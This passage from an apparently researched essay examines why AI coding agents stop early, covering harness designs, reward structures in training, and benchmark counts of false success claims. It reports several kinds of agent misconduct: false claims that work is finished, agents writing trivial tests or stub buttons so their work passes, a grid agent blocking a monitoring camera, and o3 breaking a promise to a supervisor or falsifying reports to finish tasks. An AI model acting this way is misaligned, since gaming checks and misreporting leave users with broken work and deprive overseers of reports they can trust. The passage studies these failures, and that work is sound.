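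The engineers read logs, tested the finished software and changed the harness when something went wrong, so they can describe failures in more detail than a benchmark score provides. However, they seldom report how many runs they watched or how often a fault occurred, and they often changed several things at once. They also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models it writes about. Cognition isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because it builds Devin on those models and appears in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*. These accounts are better evidence of how early stopping happens than of how common it is.

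### A project that looks finished

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes agents that build web applications over many sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the earlier ones. A common workaround is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough. Even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of a production-quality application when given only a brief instruction such as "build a clone of claude.ai".

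The agents failed in two ways. They often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features already worked and declare the job done.

Only the declaration that the work is finished is a premature stop. When an agent runs out of room, the limit ends its session, and attempting the whole application in one go doesn't suggest a low standard. The declaration does look like the work of an agent with a low standard, but a mistaken belief that nothing is left to do explains it just as well. Working code gives little sign of what is missing. If a new session opened the shop's software after the invoice repair, it would find a recent correction and a passing test. It would have no reason to look for the reminders and the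 export unless the instruction or a note mentioned them.

Anthropic's remedy was to have an "initializer" agent expand the user's instruction into a list of features before any coding began. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing. Each entry includes the steps an agent has to follow to check the feature as a user would. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to open the main page, click the button, and verify that a new conversation starts, the welcome screen appears, and the conversation is listed in the sidebar.

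In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic staff, describe the sessions that follow. At the start of each session, the agent reads a progress log, starts the application and checks that it still works. It then picks one failing feature, builds it and tests it in a browser with an automation tool. If the feature works, the agent marks it as passing. The harness keeps starting new sessions until no failing features remain.

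With such a list, a feature counts as unfinished until a test shows that it works, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the code whether the project is complete. The list also resembles the control missing from *BABA-Bench*, because it specifies the required outcomes but not how to reach them. But Anthropic introduced it together with the log, the browser tests and the rule of one feature at a time, and doesn't report how often agents stopped early with and without it.

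The agent that builds a feature also marks it as passing on the list, so a careless test puts a false completion claim into the record that later sessions rely on. Anthropic's engineers chose a file format that their models were less likely to overwrite, but the format doesn't prevent an agent from editing the file. The list can also be wrong, and according to Wilson, an initializer that spelled out hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

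### Agents that approve their own work

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, a March 2026 report from Anthropic, one of the company's engineers found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether a page looks generic, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks with checkable results.

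Self-praise alone doesn't reveal a low standard, because an agent with a high standard may still stop early if it overrates its work. The engineer then had a separate agent, an *evaluator*, judge the work, and its early mistakes are more informative. It found real faults, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work anyway. Prabaker similarly recalls that early evaluators found bugs but put off the repairs instead of insisting on them. These evaluators had identified the faults, as had the research agents that Fei and colleagues studied, which recorded a serious flaw and delivered the report anyway.

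This is some of the better evidence for a low aspiration level, because the evaluator saw the shortfall and accepted it. It is less likely that the evaluator was saving effort, since another agent would have done the repairs, although rejecting the work would have meant another round of testing for the evaluator. But if the evaluator decided what was acceptable only after seeing the faults, it was fitting the standard to the work, which Simon's searcher doesn't do. The evaluator may also have been repeating a pattern from human code reviews, where a reviewer lists a few problems and then approves the change.

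Making the evaluator a separate agent wasn't enough to make it strict. Over several rounds, the engineer had to read its logs, find where its judgement differed from the engineer's, and rewrite its instructions. Anthropic found this much easier than making the *generator*, the agent that wrote the code, critical of its own work. The evaluator also tested the running application by clicking through it in a browser, whereas most of Advani's judge models had only a transcript.

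### Agreeing on "done" in advance

Anthropic's harness also divided the project into stages called sprints. Before work began on each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator objected to weak tests or missing cases until the two agreed on a "sprint contract". The contract for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator tested the application against the contract and also graded it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

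The harness as a whole satisfices, because it accepts the first version that meets every minimum and doesn't look for a better one. Simon's job seeker, who wants an acceptable salary, climate and level of prestige, follows the same kind of rule. Whatever rule the generator follows by itself, Anthropic improved the result by making the standard explicit, raising it and no longer letting the generator decide when to stop.

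Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a simpler version, a command called /goal that lets the user state a condition for finishing. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes an explanation that with stated criteria, Claude doesn't have to decide what is "good enough" and end the loop early. In its example, the user asks for a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a program that rates web pages, and allows five tries. When Claude tries to stop, an evaluator model checks the condition and, if it isn't met, sends Claude back to work, much like the verifier gates that Cai and colleagues tested. The explanation describes early stopping as satisficing, but it is product advice, and the command would also help an agent that wrongly believed it had finished.

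Some evidence suggests that a stated standard changes the work itself. In the design experiments, both agents received written criteria that rewarded originality and penalized generic pages. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first version of a page was better than one made without the criteria. In VIGIL, by contrast, deleting warnings from the instructions had little effect. Anthropic's criteria did more than set a higher standard, though, because they also named particular faults for the generator to avoid, such as purple gradients over white cards. The phrase "museum quality" also pushed the designs towards a particular look, which suggests that the generator was picking up a style as well as a standard.

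The generator sometimes tried less familiar designs when familiar ones weren't scoring well enough. After nine rounds on a website for a Dutch art museum, it had a polished but predictable page, which it discarded in the tenth to build a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. Prabaker reports that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 would also discard substantial work when their scores stopped improving, although his team had expected them to give up. In Simon's terms, they widened the search instead of lowering their aspirations. But at least part of this persistence came from the harness, because the engineer had told the generator to choose after each evaluation between refining its design and trying a different one, and an evaluator could ask for a fresh start.

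Scores generally rose over the rounds and the designs became more complex, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version of the page to the last one. An agent that pursues a higher score can therefore continue past the version its user would have chosen.

### One game maker built twice

To see what the arrangement added, the engineer gave Opus 4.5 the same one-sentence request twice. It asked for a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games. In one run, an agent worked alone. In the other, a planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, then the generator built them and the evaluator tested them.

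The solo version looked plausible at first, with a drawing canvas, a colour palette and a live preview. In play mode, the characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the keys. The code connecting them to the game was broken, and nothing in the interface showed this. In the version from the full harness, the player could move a character and collide with walls, though there were still faults, including a wall too high to jump over.

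Prabaker puts the full run at about six hours and $200. Anthropic reports that this was over 20 times as expensive as the solo run, so the solo run cost less than about $10. Saving money is a weak explanation for why the solo agent missed the worst fault in its game, because finding it took one press of an arrow key, not a planner and ten sprints. A cost-sensitive maximizer would skip a check that easy only if it were almost certain that the game worked, or if its objective gave little credit for a working game. Anthropic doesn't state whether the solo agent could operate a browser, and without one the check would have taken more effort.

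In the full run, the evaluator found an error in how the server matched web addresses to functions. According to Prabaker, the code passed its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, but could have failed in real use. An agent that stopped once the tests passed would have missed the error, even if it had run every test honestly.

The comparison is a single pair of runs, judged by the engineer who built the harness. The full run also had a longer specification, a second agent and far more computing, so we can't tell which of these made the controls work. But the same model could produce a playable game, so a basic lack of skill is a poor explanation for the broken one.

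Anthropic later simplified the harness for Opus 4.6. The model built for over two hours without sprints, and the evaluator tested the application only after each complete build. The engineer considered the evaluator an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could already do reliably. But the evaluator still found serious gaps in a harder project, a music production program that took about four hours and $124. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the synthesizer and drum pads had no controls. After a round of repairs, the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound.

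A button like this is a *stub*, a placeholder for a feature that nobody has built. It is hard to produce one by accident, since the agent has to write the button and leave out the recording code. The agent may have planned to add the code later and lost track, or it may have replaced the goal of a working feature with something visible and easier to achieve, a substitution that Simon distinguished from satisficing. It might be possible to tell which from the logs, but Anthropic reports only that the generator was liable to leave stubs when its work wasn't checked. Claude couldn't hear the music, so the program could pass the evaluator's tests of its controls even if the songs it produced were poor.

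### Wrapping up near a limit

Another kind of early stop depended on the agent's estimate of its remaining context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Anthropic said it had built-in "context awareness", meaning that it tracked how many tokens it had left. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports a side effect. When the model estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it summarized its progress, took shortcuts and sometimes left tasks incomplete, even if it had plenty of room left. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

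Sonnet 4.5 was better overall than earlier models and raised Devin's score on Cognition's end-to-end tests by 12%, but it stopped early in a way Cognition had not noticed in those models. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Telling it at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition had to repeat the reminder at the end.

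Cognition then got better results by switching on an optional one-million-token context window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model appeared to have far more room than it needed, and it worked normally. If the setting changed nothing else about the model, this comes close to a controlled experiment on its belief about its limit, because the apparent limit changed while the real one stayed the same. Cognition doesn't report the number of runs or the rate of early stopping under either setting.

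Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own harness. Compaction made room in the window, but Sonnet 4.5 still tended to wrap up early. Anthropic solved this with a *context reset*, in which a fresh agent with an empty window takes over from written notes. When Anthropic switched to Opus 4.5, the engineer dropped the resets because the new model had "largely removed" the behaviour. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further and says the behaviour was gone and the resets had become "dead weight". In his talk, Prabaker instead said that Opus 4.5 had context anxiety and that it disappeared in Opus 4.6.

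These accounts are compatible if Opus 4.5 showed a little of the behaviour and Opus 4.6 showed none, but Prabaker may also have misremembered the model. Cognition's account partly supports the written versions because it places the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic published no measurements of the change, so its size is unknown.

The switch to Opus 4.5 works as a natural experiment only if conditions were otherwise similar for the two models. Anthropic reports using the same harness for both. A larger context window is unlikely to explain the change, since Anthropic lists 200,000 tokens for both models in its chat plans. But it doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 received the same information about its remaining tokens. If Opus 4.5 received less, the missing information about the limit might explain why it didn't wrap up early.

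### Satisficing, budgeting or habit

A fixed aspiration level can't explain context anxiety, because a half-repaired program is no better when the context window is nearly full. It couldn't explain the search agents that answered at the deadline for the same reason. An aspiration level that fell as the window filled would be a form of budgeting.

An agent that budgets its tokens would be acting reasonably here. Suppose the next repair needs 30,000 tokens, and the agent believes it has 20,000 left when it really has 60,000. If it were right, starting the repair would leave the program half-changed, as happened to the agents that tried to build a whole application at once. Given what it believes, it does better to stop and write notes for the next session. If it believed it had a million-token window, the same agent would go ahead. Anthropic also warns Claude Code users that performance gets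 worse as the window fills, which is another reason to finish sooner.

Other details fit this explanation less well. Cognition saw the model write more summary text when its context window was shorter, and sometimes use more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, whereas an agent trying to save tokens should write few notes. The notes also left out important details of the task, and Devin did worse when it relied on them alone.

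An agent that stops early to budget its tokens should also keep working once it is told that the limit no longer matters. Anthropic suggested telling Claude in the prompt that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it shouldn't stop early to save tokens. Cognition found that instructions had to be forceful and repeated. That resistance looks more like a habit triggered by the token count than like budgeting. But an agent that budgets carefully might also keep stopping early, because compaction loses information and, as Anthropic admits, doesn't always pass on clear instructions.

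The habit may have begun as budgeting during training. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 ran many tools at once early in its context window and became more cautious near the end. It took this as a sign that the model had learned in training how many tokens its actions would use. If unfinished work at the limit had scored badly, a model could have learned to wrap up in time and kept doing so in harnesses where the limit mattered little. Giving the agent a million-token window can't show whether it is budgeting or acting out of habit, because the larger window changes both its estimate of the room left and the cue for the habit. A better test would keep the token count near the limit and vary only what happens there, for instance by guaranteeing in some runs that the next session will receive the full record. An agent that was budgeting and trusted the guarantee would keep working, while one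 acting out of habit would wrap up at the same point as before.

If training produced the behaviour, different training could remove it without making the model better at recognizing finished work. Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up because its context window was filling, or did so much less, but it also delivered the solo game maker with controls that did nothing.

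## What training rewards teach agents about stopping

Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up near a limit may have begun as a useful response to training. Agents could learn to leave ordinary tasks unfinished in a similar way. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each run, and an algorithm makes actions from high-scoring runs more likely. If runs that stop early score well, the model learns to stop early, even though developers didn't intend it to leave work unfinished.

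### How a score becomes a stopping point

*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, scores each run by applying two sets of tests to the final code. One checks whether the agent fixed the reported problem, and the other checks whether it broke anything that worked before. The run scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the shop's date bug is a training task with a pass-or-fail score like this, but the grader runs only the invoice test. The model attempts the task eight times, and in four runs it repairs only the invoice file and stops after 6 steps. In the other four, it repairs all three files and takes 20 steps. All eight runs score 1, so training doesn't favour either approach.

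If the developers subtract 0.01 per step to save computing time, the short runs score 0.94 and the long ones 0.80, averaging 0.87. Many training algorithms compare each run with its group's average, so the short runs become more likely and the long ones less likely. After enough repetitions, the model stops as soon as the invoice test passes.

Extra steps can lower the score even without a penalty. If work on the other two files has a 4% chance of breaking the invoices, the long runs average 0.96 and the short runs average 1. This difference also favours stopping early, though less strongly.

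If the grader runs all three tests and the penalty per step stays the same, the short runs score −0.06 and the long ones 0.80, so the model learns to finish. But even with a thorough grader, a model can learn to give up on hard tasks. If another 20 steps would raise the chance of success only from 0 to 10%, they would add 0.10 to the expected score but incur a penalty of 0.20, so the model scores better by quitting.

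None of these scores depends on what the agent writes at the end. A failed run gets the same score whether the agent admits the failure or claims success, so the outcome score doesn't reward honesty.

A pass-or-fail score has the same form as Simon's V(s), which is 1 for satisfactory outcomes and 0 for all others. Since a better result earns nothing extra, an agent that scores well stops at the first result that passes. By the training score, this is the best available strategy because it gets full marks in as few steps as possible, though to the shop's owner the agent looks like a satisficer with a low standard. That apparent low standard comes from the grader, and further training with a different grader could make the same model work much longer.

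### Penalties for length and tool use

Developers often add penalties because long runs are expensive and models sometimes repeat themselves. Whether a penalty encourages early stopping depends on what it applies to. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*, an agent loses credit for messages over 2,048 tokens and for faulty tool calls, up to a combined 0.25 per turn. The deduction applies to the turn that caused it, so it discourages long messages and faulty tool calls more than long runs.

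*ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to verify scientific claims using visual tools, comes closer to rewarding an early stop. Among runs that reach the correct answer, it favours those that use close to the fewest tool calls, so a run that makes an extra call to confirm its answer gets less credit than one that doesn't. Checking still earns more reward when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, so a model trained this way should learn to check only where it often makes mistakes. If its mistakes are rare in training but common in real use, it will check too little.

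Changing only the reward can lengthen or shorten an agent's runs. *ASTRA* (2026) tested this with tool-using agents on multi-part tasks, keeping the starting model, data and training algorithm the same. When the reward was recall alone, the share of sub-tasks solved, the agents made more and more tool calls until training collapsed. When it was precision alone, which falls when an agent makes incorrect or irrelevant calls, the agents became overly cautious and did little, and training also collapsed. A reward that combined the two kept run length stable.

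The shop's bug shows why rewarding precision alone favours an early stop. Suppose precision is the share of tool calls that repair a file. An agent that repairs one of the three files with one call has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. An agent that repairs all three but wastes one call has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1. The combined measure, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. The first agent scores 0.50 and the second 0.86, so a reward based on F1 favours finishing the work.

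The timing and form of a penalty may matter too. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can lead a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. *T²PO* (2026) describes a length reward that compares each answer with others to the same problem and is zero if all are equally long. Because this reward sets no target length, it can keep favoring shorter answers as long as the answers differ in length.

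But a penalty doesn't always make an agent do less. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained with identical settings, except that one received a penalty worth a fortieth of the reward for success. The penalized agent soon made fewer repeated observations and explored more of its surroundings. It became more successful only later, after the first 50 training steps.

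Graders can also reward length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that without a length penalty, a model's answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, and concluded that the model was exploiting a reward that favoured long answers. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together. A model trained on such a reward could write a long report after doing very little work, and a grader that judged by length would rate the report as thorough.

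### Writing a test and then passing it

An agent that writes its own tests can influence how thoroughly a grader checks its work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MONA* using Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. They meant the experiment to represent tasks in which developers can't fully check the result and depend on the agent for part of the evaluation.

In each run, the model first reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that correct code should produce. It then writes the code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem also came with ten to twenty tests that the model never saw, which showed whether its code worked.

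A fixed copy of the same model graded the agent's tests. It was told to check whether each input was valid and each expected output correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the code.

The researchers trained the model in two ways, with ten training runs each. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model gets credit in the first step for the score its code earns in the second. This rewards writing easy tests, because they make the second step easier. The altered training, called MONA, uses the same scores but gives each step credit only for its own score, so how easily the code later passes doesn't affect what the model learns about writing tests.

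After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better code, but their tests had begun to differ. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. Both sets of tests contained mistakes.

By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed all ten tests. The MONA agent sorted the list with Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually wrote code that returned a constant value. It scored higher than the MONA agent on the training reward but lower on the hidden tests.

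The code-length penalty probably encouraged this. Writing "return A" instead of "return sorted(A)" cuts eight characters and avoids a 0.016-point penalty. That is tiny, but when both versions pass every test, it is the only difference in their rewards. Easy tests also help because a demanding test may contain an error that makes correct code fail.

MONA co-author David Lindner explained the reason for the length penalty in an interview with Filan (2025) on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Without it, an agent could write a separate line of code for each of its tests, giving the expected output without solving the problem. The penalty discouraged this, but it also favoured code too short to solve the problem.

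Filan also asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they were correct and took the least effort. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the grading model gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, despite its instructions. If it had graded only correctness, he expected that training would have favoured neither kind, and the agent's initial tendencies would have determined which it wrote. The team didn't test this. So although the altered training removed a reason to write easy tests, the agent may have written better ones because of how they were graded.

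Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues left it room to improve by telling it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They believe this instruction affected what the model tried during training. But both agents received it, so it can't by itself explain why only one learned to write trivial tests.

This is good evidence that training can teach an agent to set itself an easy check. It isn't direct evidence about early stopping, because every run had exactly two steps and the agent couldn't choose when to stop. The altered training may not help much with false completion claims. If a grader believes a confident closing message, the agent is rewarded for it immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step.

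Another of their experiments shows that the same kind of training can make an agent do too much. A simple program, not a language model, moves around a grid and is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the run ends when it detects a box going in. Each box pushed in adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, because the second box added far more to its score than the extra steps subtracted.

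### An easy check during real coding work

Engineers who train larger agents report behaviour much like the test-writing agent's. Fu reports in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* that coding agents would reason about which tests an evaluation was likely to run, write a few easy tests of their own, and end the run as soon as those passed. This left edge cases untested and the actual requirement unmet. In office work, the agents guessed roughly what the user expected and, after very few steps, delivered something that barely met it.

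Fu first thought this was cheating but later decided it wasn't. The agents did just enough to pass the check they expected. They didn't rewrite the official tests, insert the expected answers or tamper with the score, so monitoring for known cheats wouldn't have caught them.

In this account, unlike in most benchmark results, the agents mention the grader in their written reasoning before they stop. A mistaken belief that the work is complete wouldn't explain why an agent speculates about likely tests. But Fu doesn't name the models or report how many runs showed the pattern, and acknowledges that its cause is unclear. Fu also gives no measurements to support the statement that the pattern tends to get worse in larger and more capable models. Even if that's true, it wouldn't show that size is the cause, because larger models may get harder tasks with more to leave undone.

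Fu argues that an agent can't cater to a grader until it suspects it is being evaluated, and gives an example from Cursor, a coding-tool company. An agent was supposed to fix a 2019 bug in a program called jq but couldn't reproduce it, because its copy already contained the fix. It concluded that the task was probably an evaluation and looked for the existing fix instead of writing one.

Other figures that Fu cites make this explanation less convincing for ordinary coding. In one OpenAI training run, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the share stayed at zero in tests of ability. Fixing an ordinary bug is more like a test of ability. The model could have suspected an evaluation without mentioning it, but then its reasoning wouldn't be evidence for this explanation.

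The remedies are just as hard to interpret. Fu reports large improvements from forcing the agent to continue in a loop and from training it to imitate better examples. The loop's success suggests that agents could often have done more when they stopped, as Cai and colleagues found in some of their tasks. The gains from better examples may mean that agents learned to stop early from worse ones, but good examples could also override a habit learned from rewards.

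### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have developed a way to measure how strongly a model's beliefs about a grader affect its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be part of training, part of an evaluation, or a monitor in real use.

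They distinguish this from *reward hacking*, exploiting a flaw in the score. A model that learns to mark every difficult test as "skip" without considering who grades it is reward hacking, but it needn't be reward seeking. A model can also seek reward without exploiting any flaw, for instance by doing excellent work because it expects a thorough grader. The agents that Fu describes would be reward seekers that found no loophole but expected a shallow check.

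A simple test for reward seeking is to tell the model what its grader rewards. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for an odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may recognize such a note as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want to see.

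The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In the first version, the grader rewards completing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the second these preferences are swapped. If the model follows its grader, the first copy will favor completion over honesty more than the second does, and if it follows the leadership, the reverse will happen. Because the grader and the leadership disagree in both versions, the model also can't assume that everybody wants what the grader wants.

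Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed only to improve ability and included no safety training. In one test, the agent needs a restricted file-editing tool to complete a programming task. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, based on about 300 attempts in each case.

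| Point in training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader. It broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded completion, which suggests it already acted as if the grader rewarded completion. The researchers found a similar pattern when an agent had to falsify a report to succeed.

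They also measured harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 kinds of coding task, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law as training progressed. Its choices among the other three changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but the evidence was mixed on 133 longer exercises in which the model worked as an agent. Those exercises are closer to the work that agents leave unfinished.

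The researchers tested the method on models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, learning the grader's preference shifted the original gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by an average of 33 percentage points towards that preference, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat. Training Kimi K2.5 to cheat raised its shift only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

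The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the added documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The results also cover broken promises and falsified reports rather than early stopping or false claims of completion. In the promise test, the reward-seeking choice was to finish the task by forbidden means. A reward-seeking agent will therefore stop early only if it expects unfinished work to pass. If it expects a thorough check, seeking reward could make it too determined to finish.

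### Rewards for an honest report

Developers could reduce false completion claims by scoring the agent's report as well as its result. Suppose a correct claim of completion earns 1, a false claim loses 0.5, and an honest report of partial work earns 0.3. An agent that puts its chance of success at p expects p − 0.5(1 − p) from claiming completion. This exceeds 0.3 only if p is above about 0.53, so a less confident agent does better by reporting partial work. If false claims lost nothing and honest reports of partial work earned nothing, claiming completion would never score worse than reporting partial work.

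Credit for partial work also gives the agent more reason to stop. Suppose more work has a 50% chance of completing the task, and the agent will report honestly either way. Without partial credit, continuing adds 0.5 to its expected score. With partial credit of 0.3, continuing raises its expected score from 0.3 to 0.65, a gain of only 0.35. If the extra steps subtract 0.40, the agent will continue without partial credit but stop with it. Partial credit then makes reports more reliable but leaves more of the work undone, unless the credit is small or the penalty for steps is low.

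The grader would also have to determine whether a report was true, and the judge models in Advani's tests were poor at this. For training tasks with hidden tests, the developers could compare the report with the test results instead.

An agent that seeks reward might learn to be honest only when honesty is rewarded. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information, which would include knowingly making a false report of completion. Højmark and colleagues report that the improvement from earlier training against this kind of behaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. In their own promise test, the late version of o3 was usually honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but users need honest reports even when nobody is grading.

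### Explanations without a model of the grader

An agent can learn to stop early without representing a grader. It may be repeating a habit of wrapping up that it learned from human records, or it may be poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen either tendency. If the grader runs only the invoice test, every run that repairs the invoices and ends with "the date bug is fixed" scores well. The model might learn that this is how such tasks end, or that its work was correct. Its confidence would then predict fairly accurately whether the work will pass the grader, but would be far too high given how likely the dates are to be right. The model could learn this without thinking about the grader.

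The rewards, and not imitation alone, must explain why only one agent in the MONA experiment learned to repeat trivial tests, because both agents began as the same model with the same instructions. But the agent that learned to do this needn't have understood the rewards. Training would reinforce easy tests even if the model never represented why they scored well.

The changes in o3 are harder to explain as habit, because a fixed habit wouldn't change with the grader's preference. The two copies of each version had the same training history until they read the documents, which described the preferences of the grader and the leadership without showing any model acting on them. But sensitivity to a grader in these tests doesn't establish the model's ultimate goal. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who examined o3's reasoning at the end of the same kind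 of training rejects the conclusion that it was just a reward seeker, and instead takes the view that "we can't tell what it is".

The evidence that rewards can cause early stopping is stronger than the evidence that agents stop because they are thinking about a grader. Rewards can cause it if the score is merely shallow and further work carries some disadvantage, and in the MONA experiment a closely related behaviour developed under such conditions. The evidence that agents are thinking about a grader comes mainly from observations that Fu did not count and from tests of other behaviour.

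Højmark and colleagues' method could test the second claim directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents describing a grader that reads only the closing message, and another on documents describing a grader that runs every test. Users would want complete work in both versions. If the first copy stopped earlier on the same long tasks, its belief about the grader would be affecting when it stops. If both stopped at the same point although they remembered the documents, habit or poor calibration would be the more likely cause of early stopping.

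## Whether stronger models stop early less often

The explanations of early stopping make different predictions about stronger models. Comparing weaker and stronger models is still not a simple way to test those explanations, because the usual figures combine how often a model fails with what it does after failing.

### Counting per run and per failure

Suppose the shop's owner gives an older agent 100 repairs. It fails at 60 and falsely claims success in 20 of those. A newer agent gets the same 100 repairs, fails at 15 and falsely claims success in 5 of those. False claims fell from 20% to 5% of all runs but stayed at one in three failed runs. The newer agent is better at repairs but no better at noticing or admitting that a repair has failed.

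The rate per run is the share of runs that fail multiplied by the rate per failure, so it drops when a model fails less often, even if the rate per failure stays the same. To learn why agents stop, we need the rate per failure, because we can see how an agent treats unfinished work only when some work is unfinished.

The rate per failure can also be misleading, because stronger models fail at different tasks. The newer agent's 15 failures are probably among the hardest repairs, where faults may be harder to notice as well as harder to avoid. The agent's judgement could therefore have improved even if its rate per failure did not change.

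### A robot benchmark with a hidden check

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded enough about each attempt in *CodeActionBench* to calculate both rates. Their agents control a simulated two-armed robot by calling commands or writing short programs. The 25 tasks include stacking blocks, hanging a mug on a rack and opening a microwave. The agent gets camera images and signals from the robot but not the positions of objects, so it has to judge from the images whether the mug is on the rack. It is told to end the attempt when the task is complete or it can't proceed, and to state whether it succeeded. A hidden program then checks the result.

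Each of nine combinations of model and harness attempted every task three times, for a total of 75 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness did best, with 55 successes. Claude Opus 5 had 37 in the researchers' own harness and 34 in Claude Code.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Opus 5, researchers' harness | Opus 5, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| False claims of success | 3 | 13 | 11 |
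| Failures with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| False claims per failure | 15.0% | 34.2% | 26.8% |
| False claims per attempt | 4.0% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| False share of all success claims | 5.3% | 26.5% | 26.8% |

Opus 5 made about four times as many false claims as Astra, partly because it failed about twice as often. If it had failed only 20 times in the researchers' harness but made false claims after the same share of failures, it would have made about 7 false claims instead of 13. The share of attempts that ended in a false claim would have dropped from 17% to 9%.

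The rates per failure are based on very few attempts. Astra's three false claims in 20 failures are compatible with an underlying rate from about 5% to 36%, using a 95% confidence interval. For Opus 5, the intervals are 21–50% in the researchers' harness and 16–42% in Claude Code. If Astra and Opus 5 had the same underlying rate in the researchers' harness, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five. That calculation understates the role of chance because it treats three attempts at the same task, from the same starting scene, as independent.

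The comparison also depends on whether we count failures in which the agent made no claim. For these three combinations, every such attempt hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time before the agent gave a verdict. If we leave them out, Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of 17 failures (18%), and Opus 5 did so in 48% of failures in both harnesses (13 of 27 and 11 of 23). Opus 5's rate had looked better in Claude Code because it ran out of budget more often there. The gap between Astra and Opus 5 also widens, and chance would produce one this large only about one time in eighteen. But Astra ran only in Codex, so the results don't separate the effect of the model from that of its harness.

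The same problem affects all nine combinations. Of their 491 failures, 345 ended without a claim. The 74 false claims were 15% of all failures, which would make Astra look average, but 51% of the 146 failures that ended with a claim. Claude Sonnet 5 made one false claim in 75 attempts, a lower rate per attempt than Astra's, because it hit a budget limit in 69 of them.

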